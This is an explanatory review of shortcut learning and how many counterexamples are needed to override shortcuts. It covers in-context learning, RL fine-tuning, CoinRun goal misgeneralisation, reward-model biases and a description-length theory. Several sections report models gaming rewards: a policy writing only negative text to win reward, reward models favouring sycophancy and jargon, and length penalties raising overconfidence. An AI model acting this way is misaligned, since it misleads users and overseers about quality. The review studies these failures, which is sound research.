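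A counterexample rate of 50% meant only eight examples. More informative labels sometimes helped more than counterexamples. When the labels described the type of text instead of being 0 and 1, the tuned model separated government text from fiction 96% of the time, compared with 66% with counterexamples. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning works partly by helping the model recognise a task it already knows. If so, a counterexample in a prompt may mainly help the model identify which known task is meant.

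These GPT-3 models are now very old, and a more recent study shows that a model can also give a few contrary examples too much weight. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models on two tasks that they do well when given correct examples but only at chance level without any examples. One task is to infer an operation, such as addition, from worked examples, and the other is to work out which real concepts some invented words stand for. A single corrupted example among the correct ones could mislead the models. The researchers traced part of this effect to two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in the text, and disabling these heads reduced the effect.

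One wrong example could thus do harm in 2026, while eight correct ones often failed to change GPT-3's choice of feature. The models' prior preferences probably explain this difference more than their age does. Si and colleagues found that changes to the prompt worked best when a model had little preference between the features or already favoured the intended one, and a model is unlikely to favour any particular meaning for an invented word.

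## Experiments with training by reward

In the experiments so far, each training example came with its correct answer. Developers also train language models by reward, where a scoring system rates the model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The target feature then determines which behaviour earns a reward, rather than which label is correct.

This changes what a model can learn from a counterexample. In supervised training, a model can learn the right answer to a shortcut-only example regardless of what it would have answered. Training by reward only scores what the model did, so a model that follows the shortcut gets a low score and learns what would have earned a high one only if it sometimes does something else. So the amount of evidence depends on the model's behaviour as well as the training set.

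### Film reviews with a hidden rule

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) extended the supervised experiments of Lovering and colleagues to training by reward. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a film review, usually with a short prefix. The model had to continue in a positive tone if the prompt had the target feature and in a negative tone otherwise, and a second model scored the tone. They trained GPT-2 with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes responses more likely if they score better than expected and limits how much each update changes the model. GPT-2 tends to write positive text, so they started from a version without that tendency, which presumably produced both tones from the beginning of training.

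As in the supervised experiments, the training prompts had both features, neither feature or only the shortcut. In three tasks, the target was harder to extract than the shortcut:

| Target feature | Shortcut feature | Relative extractability | Shortcut-only rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefix has "film", not "movie" | The prefix begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| The prefix gives a high rating out of ten | The word "review" follows the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
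| The first 11 tokens contain an even number of spaces | The prompt begins with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |

The last column gives the rate at which the model earned a high reward on shortcut-only prompts. With 24,576 training prompts, these rates amount to roughly 250, 1,200 and 12,300 examples. In the other three tasks, the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, with ratios from 1.33 to 5.64, and the model needed no shortcut-only examples.

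The two-factor hypothesis predicts this order, but the evidence for a graded relation is weak. The first two ratios differ by only 0.08, and each varied by about 0.05 between repeated measurements. The 50% figure has a more serious problem.

### High reward without the target

In the task with the even number of spaces, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when the rate of shortcut-only examples was high. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt.

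Simple arithmetic shows why this can pay. Let $p$ be the shortcut-only rate, with the remaining prompts split evenly between those with both features and those with neither. The two simplest strategies then choose the right tone on these shares of the prompts:

$$\text{follow the shortcut: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{always negative: } \frac{1+p}{2}$$

Always writing negative text works better than the shortcut once $p$ exceeds one third. At 50%, it is right on 75% of prompts, compared with 50% for the shortcut. A model that can't detect the target therefore does best by ignoring the prompt. Training by reward may also make this strategy hard to leave, because a model that never writes positive text never receives the reward that positive text would earn. In supervised training, the labels would still show the model when positive text is correct, and Lovering and colleagues did see much smaller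 drops there.

A model that always answers no earns full reward on shortcut-only prompts. The 50% in the table is therefore probably the point where the model stopped answering yes on positive text, which makes it a poor measure of how much evidence the model needs to learn the target. The F-score used in the supervised experiments would have revealed this problem, since a model that never answers yes scores zero.

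Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that earned a low reward on prompts with neither feature, because they judged that training had failed. They consider this representative of normal practice, since developers rarely keep a model that training has made worse. But the results therefore describe only runs that passed this test, and the test doesn't exclude models that are always negative, because negativity is the right behaviour on those prompts.

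### Mixed results on target-only prompts

Target-only prompts appeared only in testing. In the rating task, more shortcut-only training examples also raised the reward on target-only prompts, so the model seems to have learned that only the rating mattered. In the task with the easiest target, a dash at the start of the prompt, the model did well on target-only prompts even without shortcut-only examples in training. In most other tasks, shortcut-only examples didn't reliably teach the model to respond to the target without the shortcut.

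Cruz and colleagues suggest that training may have succeeded in the ratings task because both features correspond to particular tokens in particular places across all four groups of prompts, which makes it easier for the model to learn which feature matters. In the other tasks, the model may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases, with no rule for the fourth. The training data allow this, as they did in the supervised experiments.

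The researchers found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained from scratch. It read ten digits and had to write five more, in increasing order if the target was present and in decreasing order if not. The shortcut and the targets were the same as in the supervised number-sequence experiments. With the easy target (a 1 in the prompt), the model earned over 90% of the maximum reward when 10% of the examples were shortcut-only. With the hardest target (matching first and last digits), the ratio was 0.29, and the model never earned a high reward on either kind of counterexample at the same 10% rate. It also did worse on target-only prompts for hard targets than Lovering and colleagues' supervised networks had.

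Results were similar with GPT-2 large and with a version of the task that used toxicity instead of sentiment. But the researchers measured description lengths only on the smaller GPT-2 and reused them for the larger one, even though extractability depends on the learner. All the models were small even for 2023, and each task had only one shortcut.

### The coin at the end of the level

An earlier experiment shows that an agent can learn a shortcut even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and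 went to the end of the level. Researchers now call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

The team then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. At 2%, the agents reached the end without the coin about a third as often as before, and this failure became rarer as the percentage rose. However, agents also died or got stuck more often, so part of the improvement may come from runs that ended before the agent could miss the coin.

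Two percent of the 100,000 levels is about 2,000, far more than the number of counterexamples in any MSGS training set. Each altered level can also provide both kinds of contrary evidence, because reaching the end of the level no longer earns a reward, while reaching the coin elsewhere does.

Whether the agent gets this evidence depends on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was trained with the coin always at the right and still got it in 59.13% of altered levels. That was only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline that kept moving and jumping to the right at random. So an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, and training then rewards it for running right. If this happened about as often in the 2021 experiment, an agent heading for the end would have missed the reward in less than 1% of all training levels, even with the coin moved in 2% of them.

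The altered levels don't have to look much like the test levels. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin's position varied throughout training, but only within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere.

It is also unclear how to measure extractability when the agent is trained with a coin at the end of a level. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the shortcut because "move right" is a simple action, but description length applies only to features of the input. The network also learned a different shortcut for each of its two outputs. The output that estimated future reward was highest when the agent stood at the end wall, but the output that chose actions kept moving the agent right in all 114 cases when the researchers let it pass through the wall.

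### How rare can the altered levels be?

Koch and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested shares as low as 0.001% in three maze games. In one, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, about 10% of the levels had to have the cheese elsewhere for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese rather than the corner. The share was also about 10% in a game where the mouse had to learn to open chests instead of just collecting keys. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

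They also prove a simple result about why rare counterexamples may fail to override the shortcut. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and following the shortcut loses no reward except in a share $\alpha$ of levels. The shortcut then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at the shortcut. The result shows that this failure is possible, but whether a particular agent will fail also depends on its inductive bias.

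One of the experiments also suggests that the rate of counterexamples matters, not just their number. The games generated new levels throughout training, so a longer run gave the agent more altered levels at the same rate. If only the number mattered, longer training should have helped a lot, but in the dish game it made the agent only slightly more robust. In the classifiers that the Redwood researchers trained, however, the number mattered and the rate did not. This is possibly because a classifier's penalty keeps growing as it becomes more confident in a wrong answer, whereas an agent that misses a reward loses the same amount however firmly it follows the shortcut. The agent result comes from only one game, and nobody designed the comparison to separate number from rate.

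Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the share needed by training more often on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method picks out such levels without anyone naming the shortcut. In the corner game, every version of this method worked at a 1% share. The best version worked in all three games at every share above zero, but it used the true best possible reward for each level, which developers usually don't know.

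A version that estimated the best reward from the agent's past attempts did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Counterexample levels were available, but the agent rarely did well in them by chance, so its estimated regret there was small and understated how much it could learn from them.

### Shortcuts in the reward

In these games, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. When developers train a language model to give helpful answers, the reward often comes from a reward model, which can learn shortcuts of its own. It trains on pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one. It gives each response a score $r$, and the difference determines the probability that the first response is better:

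$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The target is the quality of the response, and the shortcut might be its length, flattery or style. A pair of responses is a counterexample if the person chose the one without the shortcut feature.

Such pairs are common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train four reward models. When only one response used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. So about a third of the relevant pairs contradicted a preference for lists, and nearly half contradicted a preference for jargon.

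The reward models still relied on such features. The researchers rewrote responses to add length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The added feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. They disagreed least on lists, about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too.

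This doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models give jargon much weight. The test records which response scores higher, not by how much, and the two responses are otherwise about equal, so even a very small preference for jargon would decide nearly every pair. Learning a small preference is also reasonable if the data favour jargon slightly and quality is hard to detect. A large share of counterexamples can therefore remove a strong shortcut but leave a weak one that still affects which response scores higher.

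Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on new counterexamples. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

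The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models already favoured flattery less often than people did and favoured lists about as often. The design makes overcorrection likely because the worse response has the feature in every new pair, so a reward model can fit all of them by penalising the feature. Pairs in which the better response has the feature would discourage this, but only the original data contain them. The study doesn't establish how many new pairs a reward model needs.

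Two other studies controlled the correlation directly. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding the words "Yes, you are right" to a chosen share of training responses, such as 40%. Of the methods compared, an ordinary reward model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, particularly when the share was high. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports that in a similar test, an ordinary reward model had a worst-case accuracy of 47%, compared with 49% for a random one.

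### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Once a language model trains against a reward model, it produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, which can complicate attempts to remove a shortcut. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. As the penalty rose, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

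They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. In 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict in which others had judged them at fault, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

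Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another shortcut and an overcorrection can give identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Telling them apart requires training a model against the corrected reward, or at least selecting the responses that reward scores highest, and then measuring several features at once. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence of this kind.

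### Do the same features win?

The Redwood researchers tested whether their ranking of features also held for preference training. When quality and style were correlated in the preference data, the style features that dominated in ordinary classification also dominated in the reward model. The researchers also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained the model to behave differently on two kinds of passage, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other, and then tested which feature controlled the behaviour.

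The score for agreement with the classifier's choice runs from −1, when the behaviour always followed the other feature, to +1, when it always followed the same one. DPO scored +0.80 and ordinary fine-tuning +0.81. The feature a model prefers therefore seems to depend much more on the model and the data than on which of these two methods trains it. But these checks used an earlier set of 21 features, and the DPO comparison covered only pairs that clearly differed in strength, where agreement is most likely.

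DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, so experiments with it don't test what happens when a model has to generate the evidence by acting. The Redwood researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work. Cruz and colleagues used reinforcement learning and varied the rate of counterexamples, but they trained GPT-2, a model from 2019. Lamparth and colleagues used a newer, larger model but varied the penalty, not the number of counterexamples. None of these studies trains a model of current size by reward and measures both extractability and the evidence needed to override a shortcut.

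The result of such a test is hard to predict. A larger model may extract the target more easily, but it may also extract the shortcut more easily, and the two-factor hypothesis depends on the ratio between the two. A capable model may also settle on a shortcut early and then rarely try anything else. If so, adding more counterexamples to its training tasks would help little.

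## A theory based on description length

A theory that Marty and colleagues published in March 2026 gives the number of counterexamples needed for a particular pair of features, whereas relative extractability can only rank pairs by how much evidence they need. The theory treats training as a form of compression in which the network learns whichever rule would let a sender transmit the training labels in the fewest bits.

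The sender uses a two-part code, which transmits the rule first and then the bits that correct its predictions. For a rule $r$ and $N$ training examples, the total is

$$\text{cost}(r, N) = L(r) + N\,\ell(r)$$

Here $L(r)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and $\ell(r)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to state each label once the rule is known. Only the total for the labels grows with the data. A simple rule that makes mistakes can therefore give the shortest total description of a small training set, while a complicated rule that makes none gives the shortest description of a large one.

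### The switching point

The shortcut and the target rule cost the same when the number of examples is

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{\ell_{\text{shortcut}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

The numerator is the number of extra bits needed to state the target rule instead of the shortcut, and the denominator is the number of bits the target rule saves per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description below $N^{*}$ examples, and the target rule does above it. The theory therefore uses the difference between the description lengths of the two rules rather than their ratio.

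As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the target rule costs 2,000 bits more to state and never errs. The shortcut errs on a known share $p$ of the examples, namely the counterexamples, and is calibrated, so it gives its answers a probability of $1-p$. Each label then costs the shortcut an average of

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits, and the switch comes at $2{,}000/H(p)$ examples.

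| Counterexample rate | Bits saved per example | Examples at the switch | Counterexamples at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 4,300 | 430 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 24,800 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 175,000 | 175 |

The rate falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of counterexamples needed falls only by a factor of about 2.4, because rarer exceptions take more bits to encode. A label to which the shortcut gave a probability of 10% takes 3.3 bits, and one to which it gave 0.1% takes 10 bits. Each ordinary example also takes a fraction of a bit, because the shortcut gives its label a probability slightly below 100%. This adds about 1.4 bits per counterexample at any of these rates.

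This would explain why the Redwood study, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, found that the number of counterexamples matters rather than their fraction. The formula also implies that diluting them helps slightly. Two hundred counterexamples add about 940 bits to the shortcut's description length in a training set of 2,000, 1,620 bits in one of 20,000 and 2,280 bits in one of 200,000. The total exceeds the 2,000 bits needed for the target rule only in the largest set. *When Data Imbalance Helps* found that a larger majority of ordinary examples sometimes helped, but it explains this by the training signal instead. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with it change the weights little, so the counterexamples have relatively more influence.

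Random labelling errors make the number vary even less. If 1% of labels are wrong, the errors lengthen the description under both rules, and the three counts in the example become about 480, 340 and 310.

The rate matters again when the target feature is hard to read. Suppose the target rule misjudges 1% of inputs however much data the learner has, while the shortcut fails on only 0.1%. The target rule then takes more bits to state and more bits per label, so the learner never switches to it. This may explain an exception in the number-sequence experiments, where very large training sets weakened the effect of a fixed number of counterexamples, especially when the target was harder.

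### Applying the formula to language models

The same arithmetic suggests why BERT kept the word-overlap rule. That rule covers only the 2,419 MNLI training pairs with full overlap, and it is wrong on 261 of them. Correcting a calibrated version would take about 0.49 bits per pair, or 1,200 bits in all. Adding the crude negation rule reduces this to about 710 bits, if none of the pairs that support the overlap rule contain such a negation. On these pairs alone, a proper grasp of inference would shorten the total description only if it took fewer than about 710 bits to describe. It could easily take more, though it would also help with the other 390,000 pairs.

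Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to state the robust rule, so models switch to it on smaller datasets. The MSGS experiments fit this explanation and allow a rough estimate of the rule's extra description length. With 10,000 training sentences, models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the robust rule somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3% counterexamples, which corresponds in the formula to 110 to 300 extra bits. Models pretrained on 10 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, which corresponds to 300 to 810 extra bits.

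### Keeping the shortcut and memorising the exceptions

The simple formula omits another option, which is to follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. The calibrated shortcut gets the training counterexamples wrong with slightly less than full confidence, but a network trained for long enough usually gets every training label right. If it does so by memorising the exceptions, it will fail on new counterexamples just as the plain shortcut does.

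Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, worked out the price of such a list. They were choosing between decision trees, which classify an object by a series of questions about it. Their code describes the tree and then names the objects that it gets wrong. To name $k$ exceptions among $n$ objects, the sender transmits $k$ and then says which of the possible sets of that size is the right one:

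$$\log_2(b+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $b$ is the largest value that $k$ could take. In the 1% row of the table above, with 248 exceptions among 24,800 examples, the list takes about 2,010 bits, compared with about 2,000 for the calibrated shortcut. An ideal compressor therefore saves no bits by memorising the exceptions, and including that option hardly changes the switching point.

Networks may need a different number of bits to encode each exception. Quinlan and Rivest warn that an inefficient code for exceptions leads to decision trees that are too large, while an inefficient code for trees leads to ones that are too small. They also show that the relative weight of the two parts amounts to a prior belief about how complex the true rule is. In a network, the architecture and training procedure set this weight. If a network had to fit every label and needed the equivalent of 20 bits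 to memorise each exception, it would switch to the 2,000-bit target rule at 100 exceptions, or at 500 if each exception took 4 bits.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, calculated such prices for a linear classifier, with the sum of its squared weights as the cost. The classifier has a noisy target feature, a nearly noiseless shortcut, and a large number of random features that it can use to memorise individual examples. Among all classifiers that fit the training data, training favours the one with the smallest weights. If $n_{\min}$ of the $n$ training examples contradict the shortcut, the costs are

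$$\text{shortcut plus memorising} \le a + b\,n_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{target plus memorising} \ge c\,n$$

with positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. Using the target requires memorising too, because its noise makes it misleading on a constant share of all examples. The comparison is then between $n_{\min}$ and $n$, so the fraction decides the outcome. Adding ordinary examples makes the target rule more expensive and leaves the shortcut's cost almost unchanged, the opposite of what the simple formula implies for a noiseless target.

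A similar comparison explains grokking, in which some networks first memorise their training set and only much later begin to do well on new examples. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that memorising needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a general rule does not. Above a critical dataset size, the general rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. They predicted that a network that had learned the general rule would lose it after further training on a much smaller dataset, and it did. Near the critical size, one network stayed at 83% accuracy on new examples, apparently using a mixture of memorisation and the general rule.

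If the same holds for exceptions to a shortcut, a network should stop memorising them once there are enough of them. This is an extrapolation, because Varma and colleagues tested memorisation of whole datasets. But networks do seem to memorise exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces correct answers on such minority examples during training to a small set of neurons, while accuracy on new examples of the same kind stays poor.

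### The coloured-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a network that had to sort images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and those 5 or above. Each image came from one of two environments, which are sources of data with their own correlations, like the hospitals in the pneumonia example. In one, the low digits were green and the high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

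In the main test of shortcut learning, 25% of the images came from the reversed environment, so colour gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. Correcting a calibrated colour rule takes 0.81 bits per image. The theory therefore predicts that a network will use colour until there are enough images that these corrections would take more bits in total than the extra bits needed to describe the shape rule.

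To predict the switching point, the researchers used prequential coding to estimate the description length of each rule from networks that could use only one feature. They also included partly learned versions of each rule. For example, a network that has learned only the rough geometry of the digits has a rule that is shorter to describe but makes more mistakes than the complete one.

They then trained new networks on datasets of many sizes, with all the features present. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the dataset size at which shuffling the shapes began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the colours.

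The networks switched from colour to shape where the theory predicted, but they did so gradually. Around the switching point, they used shape but still relied partly on colour. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of features. Marty and colleagues suggest that a rule using both colour and shape may be the better choice near the switching point.

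They repeated the comparison while varying how well each feature predicted the label and how complex one of the features was. When colour was less reliable, networks switched away from it sooner, as the formula predicts. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee.

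This is impressive for a theory with no parameters fitted to the observed switches, but the test was narrow. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because each estimate of description length requires training many networks from scratch. In the series that varied colour, the lowest counterexample rate above zero was 2%, so the results don't cover the much lower rates typical of natural datasets. The experiments varied the size of the training set at a given rate. Adding ordinary images while keeping the number of counterexamples fixed would have tested directly whether the number matters more than the fraction.

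### An upper limit on useful data

The theory also implies that a network can have too much data. There may be a third rule that is more complex than both the shortcut and the target rule but fits the training data best, because it uses details of where each example came from. With enough data, this rule gives the shortest total description.

In the digit images, the details were a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge. Each environment had its own set of patterns, so a network that had memorised them could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour. The two environments were equally common, which made colour useless without the watermark. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels and coloured the digits to match the flipped labels. A network that used only shape could be right at most 85% of the time, while one that combined watermark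 and colour could predict even the flipped labels but had to memorise 100 patterns to do so.

The target rule is the cheapest only between two dataset sizes. The lower limit is the switching point $N^{*}$ from before, and the upper limit is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}$$

With 15% of the labels flipped, the complex rule shortens the description by 0.61 bits per image. If stating that rule took an extra 10,000 bits (an invented figure), networks would switch from the target to the complex rule at about 16,400 images.

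The networks behaved as predicted. Their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as they began to use the watermarks. A larger set of watermark patterns delayed this shift because the complex rule then required a longer description. Noisier labels made the shift happen earlier. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting training data can protect a network from learning rules that fail in a new environment.

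The danger exists only if the target rule leaves errors for the complex rule to correct. If the labels are clean and the target rule determines every label, the complex rule saves nothing and $N_{\max}$ is infinite. Many real tasks leave some uncertainty. For example, an X-ray often leaves doubt about pneumonia, so it remains useful to know how common the disease is at a particular hospital, however many scans the network has seen. More scans from the same hospitals would only make it easier to learn the hospitals' quirks.

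Limiting the data is still difficult, because a developer would have to estimate both limits, which requires knowing about the misleading details in advance. There may also be no safe range. If the complex rule takes few enough bits to describe, the upper limit falls below the lower one, and the network switches directly from the shortcut to the complex rule. Collecting data from more environments is probably more useful than discarding data, because it makes simple shortcuts less predictive and usually gives the network more details to memorise.

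### Do networks compress this well?

An ideal compressor would describe any rule with the shortest computer program that carries it out. The length of that program is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity. Networks trained by gradient descent can arrive at descriptions far longer than this.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, studied a transformer that had to decide whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. They built one solution by hand, with weights that took about 870 bits to describe. They then trained the same kind of transformer from random weights, with an objective that rewarded short descriptions, and got a solution that took about 2.8 million bits. Both were perfect on the training data. On longer sequences, the hand-built network was still perfect, while the trained one was right 60% of the time.

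Besides failing to find short solutions, training can lose ones that a network already has. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that already solved simple formal languages perfectly, such as strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Gradient descent moved the networks away from these solutions and made them worse on new strings, with or without the usual penalties on large weights. In a separate experiment, an evolutionary search that minimised description length kept a 139-bit network for that language. With a penalty on squared weights instead, the same search ended with a 600-bit network.

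By contrast, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that minimising a network's loss plus a suitable penalty on its weights gives asymptotically optimal compression. But the proof concerns the best possible solution, for tasks whose complexity grows without limit, and Shaw and colleagues show how far ordinary training can be from that solution.

Marty and colleagues don't need to assume ideal compression, though. They measure a rule's description length by how quickly a given network learns it, so a rule with a very short program can still have a long description if that network learns it slowly. The parity and formal-language results refute the claim that networks find the shortest program, but not the claim that a network's learning curves for separate features predict which feature it will use.

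This weaker claim could be empty if any behaviour counted as compression under some code. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes this objection to theories of simplicity in general, arguing that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so calling a predictor biased towards simplicity means little until the measure is specified. The objection does not apply to the coloured-digit experiments, because their measure was specified and its predicted switching points could have been wrong.

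Whether the learning curve measures a rule's description length is a separate question. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the prequential code contains the description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with both the labels and the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, made part of this argument rigorous. They subtract the final network's loss on the labels from the total code length, and prove that for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected remainder is at least the description length of its weights. This only partly supports the method of Marty and colleagues, because the switching point depends on the difference between two description lengths, and upper bounds on both don't determine that difference.

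The theory may also describe some architectures better than others. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers and LSTMs trained on inputs with random errors both failed to learn the true rule on certain tasks. The transformers learned a simpler rule that suited the noisy inputs, while the LSTMs overfitted their training data. The transformers' failure looks much more like the behaviour of a compressor than the LSTMs' failure does.

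Ideal compression also leaves out computing time and the order of the data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note that the total information in a text is the same in either direction, yet language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. They propose measuring the information that a learner with limited computation can extract, and their simplest estimate is the area under the loss curve above its final value. Marty and colleagues use the same area to estimate a rule's description length, so their estimates already reflect the limits of the network they tested. But they trained each network only until its progress stalled, and their formula has no term for the length of training. In the experiments of Qiu, Kuang and Goel, networks with a continuous supply of new examples learned the target long after they had learned the shortcut, and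 the formula can't separate the delay caused by too little data from the delay caused by too few training steps.

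## Why gradient training favours features that are easy to extract

The compression theory predicts which rule a network will end up with, but gradient descent doesn't compute description lengths. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Another group of theories explains shortcut learning by what happens during these steps. To test them, researchers have to separate how often a feature gives the right answer from how easily a network can use it, because the two are mixed together in natural data.

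### Varying reliability and ease separately

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses constructed data to separate these properties, which it calls predictivity and availability. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the target. Each number follows a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ when the label is +1 and $-\mu$ when it is −1, so its sign usually matches the label. A $\mu$ of 1.28 makes a feature 90% reliable, and 1.04 makes it 85% reliable. The target is always 90% reliable.

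The network sees only a list of 100 values, which is the sum of two random patterns, each multiplied by one of the hidden numbers. Two controls set how available a feature is:

- Amplification multiplies the feature's pattern by a constant, like making an object larger in an image.
- Nesting passes the pattern through one or more layers of a random network, which the learner then has to undo.

Some use of a shortcut is reasonable when the target feature is an imperfect predictor. With these settings, the best possible classifier gives a shortcut that is 85% reliable about 40% as much weight as the target feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, where relying on a shortcut can reduce the loss on test data from the same source as the training data.

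Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier. They tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and scored its reliance from −1 (its answers always followed the target) to +1 (they always followed the shortcut). The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's. Amplification doesn't affect the optimal classifier, which can divide by the constant, so any effect of amplification comes from the learner.

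Networks preferred the more amplified of two features when both were 90% reliable, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less reliable. At an amplification ratio of 64, for example, they relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers and when the target was nested more deeply than the shortcut. Networks with linear units had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

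The same happened with images. Each contained a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, favoured the feature encoded by the larger shape. When the shortcut's amplification was four times the target's, the network favoured the shortcut even if the shortcut was less reliable. In another test, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which were usually shown against matching backgrounds. Its accuracy on birds with the wrong background improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

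Hermann and Lampinen had already found in *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020) that when two image features are equally reliable, a network usually favours the one that a linear classifier can read more easily from the untrained network. They also found cases where a network preferred a less reliable feature that was linearly related to the label over a more reliable one that was nonlinearly related. A linear test before training can therefore be informative, despite its weaknesses as a general measure of extractability.

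### A theorem for very wide networks

In an extremely wide network, training hardly changes how the output responds to small changes in each weight. The network then behaves as if it predicts a new example's label from its similarity to the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called the neural tangent kernel. This makes training simple enough to analyse.

Hermann and colleagues used this approach to ask how sensitive a trained network is to the amplification of each feature. They imagine multiplying feature $i$ by a factor $b_i$, and define its sensitivity $\zeta_i$ as a derivative of the match between the original network's function and the altered one. In a linear network, the two features always have equal sensitivity. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the first derivative that differs between the features is the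 ninth:

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2| = \frac{5670\,s_1^8\,s_2^8\,(s_1^2-s_2^2)}{(s_1^2+s_2^2)^9}$$

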